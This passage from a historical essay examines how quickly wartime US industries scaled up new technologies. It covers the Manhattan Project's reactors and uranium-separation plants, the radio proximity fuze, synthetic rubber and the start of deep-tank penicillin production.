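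The plutonium programme did get one small plant, X-10 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which combined an experimental reactor with a chemical pilot plant. DuPont broke ground in February 1943, but the reactor started on 4 November, too late to precede the Hanford drawings, which DuPont had released a month earlier. X-10 was also air-cooled, unlike the water-cooled reactors planned for Hanford. The Atomic Heritage Foundation notes that there was no time to build another pilot plant for the water-cooled design.

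X-10 was more useful for the chemistry. Its staff found that the process chosen for Hanford worked badly in one of the later steps, and that a rival process worked well for that step. The Hanford plants were far enough behind X-10 to include the change. X-10 also supplied Los Alamos with its first reactor-made plutonium, in the spring of 1944. Tests on this plutonium showed that one of the planned bomb designs would fail. Hanford could not have supplied any plutonium to test until at least six months later.

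### The xenon shutdown

Fermi put the first fuel into B Reactor on 13 September 1944, and the operators spent two weeks loading it and taking measurements. Shortly after midnight on the 27th, the reactor was running at a higher power than any earlier one, though only a fraction of what DuPont had designed it for. About three hours later the power began to drop, and by the evening of the 28th the reactor had stopped. By the next morning it had started up again. It reached its earlier power level, and then the power fell a second time.

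The cause was xenon-135, a by-product of splitting uranium that absorbs neutrons very strongly. The chain reaction needed neutrons to continue, so it died away as the xenon built up. Once the xenon decayed, the reaction could begin again. The physicist John Wheeler had warned that something like this might happen, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*. But nobody had seen it, because earlier reactors had run at too little power for the effect to show, according to Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up*.

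Adding fuel supplies more neutrons, which can replace those lost to xenon. The physicists' design had 1,500 fuel channels. Babcock, who worked on the reactor at DuPont, told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that he and his colleague George Graves thought it would probably fail to reach its design power. They asked for 2,004 channels, a third more. The shield blocks that the fuel had to pass through were about to ship to Hanford, but the manufacturer could still change them, and Babcock recalled the delay as acceptable. Some scientists complained that DuPont was being too cautious.

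The operators loaded the spare channels, a margin of a third, and needed nearly all of them before the power steadied with about 1,950 channels in use.

With 1,500 channels each, the project's three reactors would all have had the same defect. Running them at reduced power might have produced some plutonium, if they could run at all. Assembling B Reactor's core, piping and controls took about six months, so if a redesign had begun in October 1944, a corrected reactor would have been working in April or May 1945 at the earliest. B Reactor's first plutonium reached Los Alamos about four months after start-up, and the same interval would have put the corrected reactor's first delivery in August or September. Crawford Greenewalt, who coordinated the work for DuPont, later said that the spare channels saved the wartime schedule, and this rough estimate makes his claim believable.

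The shutdown probably did little to delay the first delivery of plutonium. Fuel normally stayed in the reactor for about 100 days, then had to sit in storage for several weeks until it was less radioactive. B Reactor's first fuel came out after 89 days, and its plutonium reached Los Alamos 39 days after that. The first batch may have contained less plutonium than later ones, because the reactor had spent much of the autumn below full power. So the shutdown mostly delayed Hanford's production of plutonium in quantity.

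### Y-12 and the faulty magnets

Oak Ridge had three plants for separating uranium-235, each using a different process. Y-12 used large magnets to separate the isotopes, a method Ernest Lawrence had developed at Berkeley. The magnets and the vacuum tanks between them formed an oval that the builders called a racetrack. Enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, took two stages, the first in an Alpha racetrack and the second in a smaller Beta racetrack.

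In January 1943 Groves told the contractors he wanted the first racetrack, with 96 tanks, running by 1 July, and 500 tanks by the end of the year, though the design of the tanks was still changing. Builders broke ground on 18 February, a month before the project agreed on the final plans, and soon they were working faster than the draughtsmen could supply blueprints.

In July, Los Alamos warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as the lab had thought, and Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12. Lawrence wanted to install improved equipment in the racetracks already under construction, but Groves allowed the change only from the fifth racetrack on.

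Start-up trials ran from October to mid-December 1943. Vacuum tanks leaked, and the magnets pulled some of them out of line. Welds failed, circuits broke down and the new operators made frequent mistakes. The worst fault was in the magnet coils, which short-circuited because their cooling oil contained rust and dirt. Groves inspected the racetrack on 15 December, shut it down and had the coils returned to their manufacturer for cleaning.

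The second racetrack started in mid-January and did little better, despite measures to keep its oil clean. By the end of February it had produced about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12%. The first four Alpha racetracks did not all run at the same time until April 1944, four months late, and they still produced much less than planned. The first Beta building opened in March, but its equipment needed a complete redesign.

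According to the Department of Energy (2013), workers at Oak Ridge built an experimental racetrack in the summer of 1943 to test Y-12's Alpha design and train operators. But the company that would run the plant was already behind schedule with its test models, and builders had been working on the main plant since February. Any lessons from the test unit came too late to change much before start-up.

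### K-25 without its key component

K-25 separated uranium by gaseous diffusion. Pumps forced uranium in the form of a gas through a porous metal barrier, which let slightly more of the lighter uranium-235 through each time. The plant needed thousands of pumps and barrier units in a row, and in 1943 nobody could make a barrier that was good enough.

Work began on the plant's power station in June 1943 and on the main building in September. The main building was U-shaped and half a mile long, with about 2 million square feet of floor space. The Army began building it before knowing whether researchers could develop a good enough barrier for the process to work. Waiting for the barrier would have saved money if the process had failed, but it would have delayed construction until the research was finished.

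K-25 was meant to produce fully enriched uranium by itself, but in late summer 1943 Groves cut out the most troublesome part of the plant and planned for it to supply half-enriched material to Y-12 instead. By the following spring, problems with the barrier were so severe that he expected K-25 to enrich uranium only very slightly. Even the British, who had championed the process, gave up on it in the summer of 1944. Groves ordered a crash programme on the barrier, in which factories would make so much of it that there would be enough even if only a small share was usable.

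The barriers were in place by the winter of 1944–45, when K-25 was undergoing its last leak tests. By March 1945 its operator, Union Carbide, had fixed most of the faults. Once the barriers worked, the plant started up more smoothly than Y-12 had. Some of its commissioning problems may have been solved before the barriers arrived, though the official history gives no breakdown.

### S-50 and running the plants in sequence

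Groves added the third uranium plant only when the other two were in trouble. Philip Abelson, a Navy physicist, had been separating uranium isotopes by thermal diffusion, which uses heat in tall columns. The project's leaders had looked at his research in 1942 and decided the method would take too long. In late April 1944, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested to Groves that even slightly enriched uranium from Abelson's process might help Y-12.

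Groves gave a contractor ninety days to build S-50, a thermal diffusion plant with 2,142 columns. The schedule was conceivable partly because Abelson was already building a 100-column plant in Philadelphia, which the contractor could copy about 21 times. K-25's power station was also almost ready, while K-25 itself was not, so the station could supply the large amount of steam that the process needed.

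It isn't clear exactly how fast S-50 was built. The official history dates the start of the ninety days to 27 September 1944, which is probably a mistake for 27 June, since Groves had sent people to look at Abelson's plant soon after Oppenheimer's letter. S-50 was still unfinished that winter, producing only small amounts from the columns that were ready, and was complete around March 1945. Ninety days was therefore enough to get part of the plant working, but the whole plant took between six and nine months.

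Groves had begun with separate routes to the same product, but now used the plants in sequence. S-50 and K-25 enriched the uranium slightly, the Alpha racetracks enriched it further, and the Beta racetracks finished it. A racetrack could process only a limited amount of uranium a day, so doubling the share of uranium-235 in its feed would roughly double the amount of uranium-235 it collected with the same magnets, tanks and operators.

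Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, drew up the schedule for where each material went. This was complicated because each plant's output kept changing and the Alpha racetracks needed modifications to accept enriched feed. By March 1945 Oak Ridge was sending Los Alamos enough uranium-235 for its experiments, and by the summer there was enough for one bomb. The sequence was only partly responsible, because better maintenance and chemistry had also made the racetracks much more reliable over the winter. The surviving figures do not separate the two effects.

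### How long building and commissioning took

The times below are approximate. For B Reactor, commissioning runs from the end of construction to full rated power. For the other plants, it ends when the plant was doing useful work, though not always at its planned rate.

| Plant | Construction | Commissioning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B Reactor | 10 months (October 1943 to August 1944) | about 5 months | about 15 months |
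| Y-12, first four racetracks | 8 months (February to October 1943) | 6 months, with output still below plan | 14 months |
| K-25 | 15 to 17 months (from September 1943) | 1 to 3 months | 18 months |
| S-50 | overlapped with commissioning | overlapped with construction | 6 to 9 months |

These plants used unproven processes, yet they nominally took less time than the 31-month average for new aircraft plants, which made known products. This comparison overstates Oak Ridge's speed, because in the winter of 1944–45, about two years after groundbreaking, Y-12's racetracks were still producing less than they were designed to. The bomb programme also needed only kilograms of material, so a plant could run badly and still succeed, whereas an aircraft plant that produced a twentieth of its schedule would have been a failure.

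Commissioning also took up an unusually large share of the time at Y-12. The plant took eight months to build and then six months to get working. The builders had saved time by skipping the stage in which engineers usually find faults, so they had to find them in a full-size plant that already employed almost 5,000 operating and maintenance staff.

### What the parallel bets cost

By the end of the war the project had spent about $2.2 billion, more than half of what the country invested in all its aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. In December 1942 its leaders had itemised only $500 million, as much as K-25 alone ended up costing. Part of the increase came from pursuing several processes at once, but every plant also cost more than expected.

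*Project Management in Extreme Situations* puts the Manhattan Project's peak workforce at 130,000. In the spring of 1945, Y-12 needed almost 22,000 workers to run, and K-25 needed another 12,000. Planners had expected Oak Ridge to house 13,000 people, but by September 1945 it housed 75,000. Skilled workers and physicists were scarce throughout. Late in 1944 the project's leaders moved every scientist they could spare from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos.

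Y-12's magnets needed large amounts of copper, which was scarce in wartime, so the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury and used it for the coils instead. Silver conducts electricity at least as well as copper, and the Treasury's was sitting in vaults. Electronic tubes, generators and regulators had no such substitute, and shortages of them threatened Y-12's deadline more than anything else.

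Some of this spending went on equipment that had no long-term use. The Department of Energy notes that after the war gaseous diffusion proved the most efficient of the wartime processes, and was the only one the United States used to enrich uranium during the Cold War.

### How parallel bets bought time

Economists have used the Manhattan Project since the 1950s as an example of a "parallel approach", in which a manager pursues several solutions to a problem at once. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) traces the idea to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. The RAND economist Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that the approach makes most sense when nobody knows enough to choose between the solutions and there is too little time to try them in turn.

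If each process has the same independent chance p of working in time, the chance that at least one of n processes will is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each process has an even chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 50% with one process, 75% with two, about 88% with three and about 94% with four. Each extra process adds half as much as the one before. This is in line with RAND's conclusion that trying more than three or four adds little.

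Nelson expected managers to run cheap early studies in parallel and then drop the weaker candidates. Groves did some of that when he cancelled the centrifuge, but he built full-size plants for three processes, which is far more expensive. Lenfle points out that the theory also assumes the options are fixed from the start and that one will be chosen, whereas the Manhattan Project added thermal diffusion halfway through and combined processes instead of choosing between them.

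Under the formula, the uranium programme would count as a near failure. Neither Y-12 nor K-25 did what its designers had intended in time for the war, and S-50 could never have made weapons material alone, but together the three plants produced enough. Pursuing several processes is therefore worth more when a partial success in one can make up for a shortfall in another. That was possible at Oak Ridge because all three plants handled uranium, and it would not have been if one had been a plutonium plant.

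There is also good reason to doubt that anyone could have picked the winning method in advance. The project's experts included some of the best physicists and engineers in the world, and their ranking of the methods changed completely about every year. In the autumn of 1942, some advisers considered relying only on Lawrence's electromagnetic method. In December, a review committee ranked gaseous diffusion first and recommended only a small electromagnetic plant. By mid-1944, Lawrence was arguing that Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, was the only possible route to a bomb by 1945.

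K-25 took about 18 months from the start of its main building to working order. If Groves had relied on Y-12 and started K-25 only in April 1944, when the first four racetracks were running and clearly would not be enough, K-25 would have been working around October 1945, after Japan's surrender. Continuing barrier research in the meantime might have cut a few months from the 18, but a building that size would still have needed most of that time.

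Skipping the pilot plants probably saved time too, despite the faults that followed. The X-10 pilot reactor took nearly nine months from groundbreaking to its first chain reaction. If Y-12 had waited that long for a pilot racetrack, it would have lost about nine months to avoid a four-month delay. This calculation is crude, because a pilot plant might have led to a better design, and some of the four months would have been lost anyway.

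*The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* (Acquisition Talk, 2020) quotes a passage in which Lenfle and a co-author say that experienced project managers react with distaste when they hear how the project was run. Their training has good reasons behind it, since a peacetime company that built three factories for an unproven process would usually go bankrupt, and it could not borrow the Treasury's silver. The gamble was reasonable only because the government put an enormous value on each month saved and could afford to lose most of the money.

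### Could commissioning have gone faster?

The Hanford reactors provide something close to a natural experiment on how much prior knowledge speeds up a start-up. B Reactor took about five months from the end of construction to reach full power. F Reactor, the last of the three, took less than two months. It was finished in early February 1945 and reached its rated power before the end of March. (The Department of Energy's page on the reactors gives the completion dates of D and F in the opposite order, but D was half built in July 1944, before work on F had begun.) F's operators knew about xenon poisoning and had two working reactors to learn from. But knowledge was probably not the only reason F was faster, because fuel had been short when B Reactor was nearing completion and was in better supply for F.

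Better preparation would have prevented some of the faults at Y-12 but not others. Running a full-size test magnet for a few months might well have revealed the rust in the cooling oil, which was an ordinary engineering problem. The second racetrack, which started only a month after the first failed, had clean oil but still broke down constantly because its operators were still learning and many of its parts were defective.

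K-25's delay came before commissioning, because no one yet knew how to make the barrier. More research before 1943 would have helped a great deal, but it would also have taken time. The first government contracts to study gaseous diffusion dated only from July 1941, according to the Manhattan District history of the plant. The difference between knowing a reaction and knowing how to run it in a factory also mattered for synthetic rubber, another new process industry of the war.

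Even a perfectly designed reactor at Hanford, started by an experienced crew, would have taken about four months to deliver its first normal batch of plutonium, because the fuel had to spend time in the reactor and then in storage. In 1945 the operators lengthened the storage period from 35 days to 60.

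## The radio proximity fuze

The United States made 22 million radio proximity fuzes in under three years, and engineers kept correcting the design as output rose. A shell with the fuze worked or failed within a minute or so of leaving the gun, whereas Hanford's engineers waited months for each batch of plutonium.

### A radio in the nose of a shell

A fuze is the part of a shell that sets off the explosive. In 1940, heavy anti-aircraft guns used time fuzes, which went off after a set time. The crew estimated how long the shell would take to reach the aircraft and set the fuze to that time before firing. A small error made the shell burst too early or too late to do any damage. A proximity fuze needed no setting, because a nearby aircraft triggered it.

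According to the Navy's official account, Rowland and Boyd's *The VT Fuze* (1953), a small radio in the fuze sent out continuous waves, and an aircraft reflected some of them back. The returning waves had a slightly different frequency because the shell and the aircraft were moving relative to each other. The two sets of waves combined into a low-frequency signal that got stronger as the shell approached. At about 70 feet, the signal was strong enough to trip an electronic switch, which released the charge that fired the detonator.

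British scientists were developing proximity fuzes for bombs and rockets, but they thought that making one tough enough to be fired from a gun would be impossible during the war, according to the Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*. A naval gun accelerated the shell at about 20,000 times the force of gravity and set it spinning almost 500 times a second. The fuze's radio depended on five vacuum tubes, which were fragile glass bulbs with thin wires inside. The whole fuze had to fit into a space the size of a pint milk bottle and be cheap to make in very large numbers.

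### From hearing aids to the first production fuzes

The work began in August 1940 under the physicist Merle Tuve, who led Section T of the government's National Defense Research Committee. Late that year his staff mounted ordinary miniature tubes in blocks and dropped them onto concrete and armour plate. The tubes, which included some made for hearing aids that were already small enough for a fuze, proved surprisingly tough.

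The group next fired homemade projectiles straight up from a gun made of gas pipe in a farmyard, so that they fell back into the field. Engineers could then take them apart to see what had broken and strengthen that part.

| Date | Event | Months since research began |
|---|---|---|
| August 1940 | Section T begins work | 0 |
| April 1941 | A radio keeps transmitting throughout a shell's flight | 8 |
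| September 1941 | A complete fuze works at the end of its flight | 13 |
| 29 January 1942 | 52% of a batch from a pilot line work | 17 |
| September 1942 | The Navy accepts the first production fuzes | 25 |
| 5 January 1943 | First enemy aircraft shot down | 29 |
| End of 1944 | Output passes 40,000 a day | 52 |
| Mid-1945 | Output reaches about 70,000 a day | 59 |

In the January 1942 test, the Navy fired the fuzes over five miles of water and counted those that burst as they neared the surface. Enough of them did that the Navy told the Crosley Corporation, a radio maker in Cincinnati, to begin pilot production at once. Crosley's first accepted fuzes came about eight months later, less than half the 18 months that a new aircraft plant took on average. But Crosley had a head start, because the Navy had first contacted it in October 1941, according to NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons.

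The Navy also committed more than $50 million before anyone had fired a fuze at a real target. The first target, in April 1942, was a small aircraft hung from a balloon. In August the cruiser *Cleveland* fired at radio-controlled planes in Chesapeake Bay. The trials were meant to last several days, but four bursts destroyed all three available planes on the first day.

### Output and cost

The daily rates below come from Rowland and Boyd and from *APL and the VT Fuze*, a history by Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that took over the programme in 1942.

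| Date | Fuzes a day | Doubling time since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1942 | 500 | |
| End of 1944 | more than 40,000 | about 4 months |
| Mid-1945 | about 70,000 | 8 to 9 months |

The starting figure of 500 fuzes a day in October is somewhat doubtful. At that rate, the factories would have made about 15,000 that month, but only 5,000 fuzed shells had accumulated at the Navy's depot in California by mid-November. The depot may have been slow to fit the fuzes into shells, but if October's output was actually 150 a day, the first doubling time falls from about 4.1 months to 3.2.

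Fuze output doubled about every four months, almost exactly as fast as bomber output at Ford's Willow Run plant between January 1943 and April 1944. But the fuze makers kept up that average for 26 months and achieved 6.3 doublings, compared with Ford's 3.6, partly because their growth was spread across several companies rather than confined to a single plant. Demand also kept growing, because the American and British armies wanted fuzes for their artillery and eventually used more than the navies did.

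Total production had reached 22,073,481 fuzes by 14 August 1945. Johns Hopkins APL puts output at 1.29 million by December 1943 and 8.3 million in 1944, which leaves about 12.5 million for the first seven and a half months of 1945. Rowland and Boyd give a higher figure for the end of 1943, almost 2 million. With either figure, manufacturers made more than half of the fuzes in 1945.

The price of a fuze fell from $732 in the experimental stage to $18 in 1945. Most of the early tubes were handmade samples, so much of that 98% fall probably came from the move to factory production. The price of a tube that was already in production fell by a similar proportion, from $5.50 to less than 40 cents. The whole programme cost a little over $1 billion, or about $46 per fuze, which may be a better measure of what the country paid for each one.

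### Radio makers, a car-parts firm and Hoover

By the end of 1944, 87 companies held the Navy's main contracts for the fuze and worked on it in 110 plants, with more than 2,000 suppliers and subcontractors. Only six plants did final assembly. Jackson reproduces the Navy's production figures for them in *The American Automobile Industry in World War Two*. Sylvania, a tube maker, and Crosley each assembled more than 5 million fuzes. RCA assembled nearly 5.9 million at two plants, one of which had made radios before the war. McQuay-Norris, a maker of car parts, and Eastman Kodak, the camera company, assembled the other 5.3 million between them.

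Radio plants presumably converted to fuze production much more easily than car plants had converted to aircraft engines. Some component makers moved further from their usual business. Hoover, the vacuum-cleaner company, made mercury switches that kept the fuze from going off during handling or inside the gun.

Development continued after production started, so many plants ran a pilot line next to the assembly line. They held two contracts, one with the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance for production and one with the government's research office for development. The arrangement caused friction at first, because the researchers kept giving advice to company engineers who had daily quotas to meet. Eventually they divided the work so that the research office handled testing, quality control and engineering guidance, the companies ran the assembly lines, and the Bureau approved design changes.

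Constant changes disrupted production less than at Willow Run, because a fuze plant could try a change on its pilot line while the assembly line kept running.

### Firing the fuze to find its faults

In early tests in full-size naval shells, many fuzes set off the shell too soon. Engineers traced much of the trouble to a tube with two filaments, the thin wires that heat it. Interference between the filaments produced noise in the same frequency range as the echo from an aircraft. The engineers switched to a tube with one filament, adjusted the amplifier to respond less to noise, and made the battery more rigid so that its voltage would fluctuate less.

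Broken glass was another common fault. RCA began developing tubes with metal shells as an alternative, but better glass and mounting solved the problem first.

By mid-1942, 70% of a group of factory-made fuzes worked, up from 52% in January. Even after the trials on the *Cleveland*, the Navy wrote what *The Proximity Fuze* (Howeth, 1963) calls "fluid specifications", which let the factories add later improvements. One was a new battery. The first fuzes used dry batteries that lasted only about three months in the South Pacific. The new battery kept its liquid in a glass capsule that broke when the gun fired, and the spin of the shell then forced the liquid between the battery's plates. Because the battery produced no power before then, it could be stored indefinitely.

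The first production model, the Mark 32, was too large and too hard to make for the army's needs. Engineers made later models smaller and simpler. Altogether the laboratory had to adapt the fuze into 30 models for the American and British forces, whose guns differed in size, muzzle velocity and spin.

The Navy used the same kind of test to check the quality of each lot. In October 1942 it took 10% of each day's consignment from California, flew the samples to its proving ground in Virginia and fired them. At 500 fuzes a day, that meant about 50 test shots. The tested share fell as output grew and averaged 1.8% over the whole war, or 388,324 fuzes. Among manufacturers, it ranged from 0.7% at McQuay-Norris, which made a single type of howitzer fuze, to 3.7% at Kodak, which made several types.

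Fifty shots give a rough but useful measure of how reliably a factory's fuzes work. If half of them work, a sample of 50 will usually show a success rate between 36% and 64%. At 50 shots a day, engineers could probably detect a rise from 50% to 70% after testing the old version for one day and the new version for another. To detect a rise from 50% to 55%, they would need about 800 shots of each version, or 32 days of testing. At a production rate of 70,000 fuzes a day, testing 1.8% would provide more than 1,200 shots a day, enough for the same comparison in under a day and a half if all of them went to one model. With many models in production, the comparison would have taken longer.

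### A pass mark of 50%

The Navy accepted proximity fuzes even if only half of them worked, whereas ordinary time fuzes worked 90% to 95% of the time. According to a second NavWeaps essay, Tuve likewise told his laboratory staff to aim for "an 80 percent job" and said that the best job in the world was a failure if it came too late.

The low standard made sense because a working proximity fuze was much better than a time fuze. In 1943 about a quarter of the anti-aircraft shells fired by the Navy's 5-inch guns had proximity fuzes, and those shells accounted for 51% of the aircraft shot down. Even counting duds, each was therefore about three times as effective as a shell with a time fuze.

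The safety requirement was that no more than one shell in a million burst at the muzzle, where it could kill the gun crew. Firing samples could not prove that fuzes were this safe, because being 95% sure would have taken about 3 million shots without a muzzle burst, nearly eight times as many as the Navy tested in the whole war. So inspectors also checked the safety parts separately. They spun samples of the mercury switches to time how quickly the mercury moved, handled them roughly, and then X-rayed them.

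### Making the tubes by the million

Rowland and Boyd call the tubes the greatest problem in production. Jackson gives that distinction to the mercury switches, but the record of the tube makers supports Rowland and Boyd. In a letter of September 1944, which Johns Hopkins APL quotes, Tuve described what happened to the first five companies he had asked to make tubes:

- The first spent two years and a great deal of money on pilot lines but never got beyond laboratory quantities.
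- The second never made more than 4,000 tubes a day.
- The third started with fairly good tubes in 1940 but could never exceed 20,000 a day, because its design was unsuited to fast production.
- The fourth was making 260,000 a day.
- The fifth made 2 million tubes, but their quality was so poor that the programme set them aside early in 1943.

All five companies had designed tubes that could survive being fired from a gun. But each fuze used five tubes, so the third company's best rate was enough for only 4,000 fuzes a day, a tenth of what the assembly plants were making by the end of 1944. The fourth company was evidently Sylvania, which became the only supplier after the Navy cancelled the other firms' contracts. It spread the work over 23 plants and was making between 400,000 and 500,000 tubes a day by the end of the war. The whole American tube industry had made 600,000 a day in peacetime.

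The programme was fortunate to have started with several tube makers. If Tuve had chosen one in 1940 based on its samples, he could easily have picked a firm that would never produce enough. Backing several tube makers cost much less than building three kinds of uranium plant, and in this case one option did prove better than the others.

Batteries also needed new capacity. The National Carbon Company built a large plant in North Carolina to make them, and by the end of the war, together with Kodak and Hoover, it was making about 100,000 a day, well above fuze output.

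### Small products and quick correction

Even in October 1942, the fuze engineers got more test results in a day than the number of bombers Willow Run delivered in all of 1942. A failed test used up one fuze and one shell. At the programme's average of $46 per fuze, all the fuzes tested during the war cost about $18 million, less than 2% of total spending. At Hanford, by contrast, the xenon problem did not appear until a full-size reactor was running.

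Producing many fuzes helped because each test was also quick and gave a clear result. A new bomber engine design might run well for a hundred hours before it failed, and making thousands of engines would not shorten that wait. Small drones, which armies now use in very large numbers, are more like the fuze in this respect.

Quick testing sped up development less than one might expect. The first accepted production fuze came 25 months after research began, only nine months less than the main American combat aircraft typically took to reach production. Firing a shell took seconds, but engineers still had to work out why a part had failed, redesign it and wait for new handmade samples.

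Firing tests could show within a day that a tube was strong enough, but they revealed little about which companies could make it in the numbers the programme needed. The programme did not learn that until 1943 or 1944.

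## Synthetic rubber and penicillin

Some companies that designed good tubes for the proximity fuze never managed to make them in quantity. Whole industries faced the same difficulty with synthetic rubber and penicillin. In 1941 chemists could make both in small amounts, but the United States had no large factory for either. In 1945 the country made 756,000 tons of its main synthetic rubber and more than 300 times as much penicillin as in 1943.

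### The loss of Asian rubber

Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled most of the rubber plantations in Southeast Asia. Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, puts the loss at 97% of the American supply. The United States had used 781,000 long tons of natural rubber in 1941 (a long ton is 2,240 pounds). Its stockpile peaked at 634,000 tons in April 1942, which was less than ten months' supply at that rate.

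The government could have prepared earlier. By November 1940 it was planning a synthetic rubber industry based on proposals from Standard Oil of New Jersey. Jesse Jones, who controlled the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, cancelled the plan in February 1941 because he did not want to spend public money on expensive plants without an emergency. A month later he offered to pay for four small plants of 2,500 tons a year each, but not for any plant to make butadiene, the main ingredient. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, nobody had begun building a butadiene plant.

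### One recipe and shared patents

The programme relied mainly on Buna S, a German invention that American officials renamed GR-S (for "government rubber" and styrene). Manufacturers polymerised about three parts butadiene, a gas, with one part styrene, joining the small molecules into long, elastic chains. Standard Oil held the American rights through its agreements with the German chemical cartel IG Farben.

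From December 1941 the companies in the programme agreed to share patents and technical information. Solo (1959), in *Synthetic Rubber*, accepts that these agreements let the companies start work with little negotiation. He also thinks they discouraged improvement, because a company running a government plant received the same fixed fee whether or not it improved the process. In 1942 that was probably an acceptable drawback, since the immediate need was for plants that worked at all.

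In May 1942 the government also decided to build all the new polymerisation plants to one design, mainly to save scarce materials. The design was a compromise between four rubber companies' designs, and nobody had ever operated a plant like it. Polymerisation still caused no serious trouble, but butadiene was much harder to get.

### The Baruch committee

In August 1942 President Roosevelt asked the financier Bernard Baruch and the presidents of Harvard and MIT to investigate the rubber shortage. In *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942) calculated that the armed forces and other essential users would need 842,000 tons over the next year and a half, even if passenger cars got no new tyres. Stocks and imports would supply only 631,000 tons. The committee recommended nationwide petrol rationing and a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, purely to save tyres.

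In September 1942 none of the programme's large plants was complete, and construction had not started on many. The committee thought several processes outside the programme were promising, but it advised the government to stop changing processes and "bull the present program through". It also recommended putting one administrator in charge of rubber. Roosevelt appointed William Jeffers, a railway president, whose main job became getting equipment for the plants ahead of other war programmes.

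The committee expected about 400,000 tons of GR-S in 1943 if everything went to schedule, and fewer than 200,000 if construction slipped by four months. The plants made about 182,000 tons. Solo fairly calls the programme a failure by its own targets, but the delay behind the shortfall was short. When output is growing this quickly, opening plants a few months late can halve the year's production.

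### Butadiene from alcohol and petroleum

Butadiene had no other commercial use, so there were no existing supplies to divert. Producers could make it from petroleum products or from alcohol, which distillers could ferment from grain. Standard Oil's plan used only petroleum, which was likely to be cheaper after the war. Officials believed there was no alcohol to spare until a congressional committee found some in the spring of 1942. Jones told Baruch's committee he had thought alcohol was only good for drinking.

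The alcohol plants were simpler and began production sooner. According to the West Virginia Encyclopedia, builders at Institute, West Virginia, began the first alcohol unit in April 1942, and it was producing in January 1943, less than ten months later. All three large alcohol plants opened in 1943, while the three largest petroleum plants started production in 1944. Solo gives butadiene output by source, in short tons of 2,000 pounds.

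| Source | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 129,685 | 361,731 |
| Petroleum | 27,750 | 195,874 |
| Total | 157,435 | 557,605 |

Alcohol supplied 82% of the butadiene in 1943 and 65% in 1944. By August 1944 the alcohol plants were producing nearly twice their rated capacity. The Phillips petroleum plant never exceeded 60% of its rated capacity that year, and a plant at Toledo that opened in June was running at 50% by the last quarter.

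The petroleum plants also competed with the aviation fuel programme. Refineries could turn butylene, a gas they produced from oil, into either butadiene or high-octane petrol for military aircraft. Both programmes needed the same pumps, heat exchangers, engineers and construction crews. Baruch's committee had thought the conflict "need not become serious", but by February 1943 officials were cutting back butadiene production from petroleum to protect the fuel programme. In the summer of 1944 they diverted butylene to aviation fuel again, because the alcohol plants could make up the lost butadiene.

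The committee had also asked for 100,000 tons a year of "quick butadiene" from converted refinery equipment. It expected the conversions to take six months, with equipment left idle by the fall in demand for petrol. By the time work began, most oil companies were too busy to take part. Those that did used a lot of second-hand equipment, and some had to replace much of it. The results were disappointing, but the purpose-built plants were not ready, so naphtha cracking, the process the conversions relied on, supplied nearly all the petroleum butadiene in 1943, at 27,350 tons.

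Solo argues that, in hindsight, the country needed only 163,000 tons of alcohol capacity beyond what it built, instead of 415,500 tons of petroleum capacity. His calculation assumes that the alcohol plants ran at almost double their rated capacity, which nobody could have counted on in 1942. The committee had heard that butadiene plants might exceed their ratings by 15% to 20%. At rated capacity, replacing petroleum entirely would have taken about 355,000 tons of additional alcohol capacity. Even this larger figure supports his wider point, because alcohol plants were quicker to build and needed less of the equipment that was scarce.

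### How fast rubber output grew

The Polymer Science Learning Center gives yearly output of GR-S from 1942. The doubling times below are calculated from its figures.

| Year | GR-S, long tons | Doubling time since previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | negligible | |
| 1942 | 3,721 | |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 2.1 months |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 6.4 months |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 69 months |

Denain and Rivière, who compare several sudden rises in demand, put the growth of American synthetic rubber output at 4.65-fold a year. The GR-S series gives a somewhat higher average of 5.9-fold a year between 1942 and 1945. Including every kind of synthetic rubber would probably lower that average, because firms already sold some speciality types before the war. No average describes this growth well, because output rose 49-fold in 1943, 3.7-fold in 1944 and only 13% in 1945. From 1942 to 1944, the average was 13.4-fold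 a year.

Denain and Rivière also say that the industry took four years to build from near zero. That is right if the count starts with the plan of November 1940, but the government held the work back for more than a year of that time. Before the committee's report, the War Production Board had planned to make 705,000 tons of GR-S a year. The plants averaged 95% of that rate in 1944 and output was still rising, so they probably reached the full rate in the second half of the year, a little under three years after Pearl Harbor.

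The small rise in 1945 is weak evidence of how much the plants could make, because by 1944 the country could not use all the GR-S it produced. GR-S heated up more than natural rubber when flexed, so manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber for most products, and aircraft tyres needed natural rubber alone. Blends also took longer to mix. From January to August 1944, the capacity of the mixing mills limited how much rubber of any kind the industry could turn into goods. In the first half of that year, stocks of unused synthetic rubber more than doubled, to 104,495 tons, while natural rubber ran dangerously low.

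The government spent about $700 million on 51 plants, roughly half of it on butadiene. Field estimates that it could have bought and stored an equal amount of natural rubber before the war for about $780 million, and avoided the cost of running the plants. A stockpile would also have been available the day Singapore fell, which no ramp-up could have matched.

### From bottles to deep tanks

Penicillin is an antibiotic made by a mould, which producers first grew on the surface of a shallow layer of liquid in flasks, pans or milk bottles. Doubling output meant roughly doubling both the number of vessels and the work of filling, emptying and cleaning them. Researchers at Oxford used hundreds of these vessels in 1940. Britain could not establish large-scale commercial production and turned to the United States in 1942, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Making Yellow Magic*.

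Researchers at a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, worked on growing the mould throughout the liquid instead, by constantly stirring the liquid and supplying it with air. This let producers use deep tanks. A 7,500-gallon tank holds about 28,000 litres, as much as 140,000 bottles each holding a fifth of a litre.

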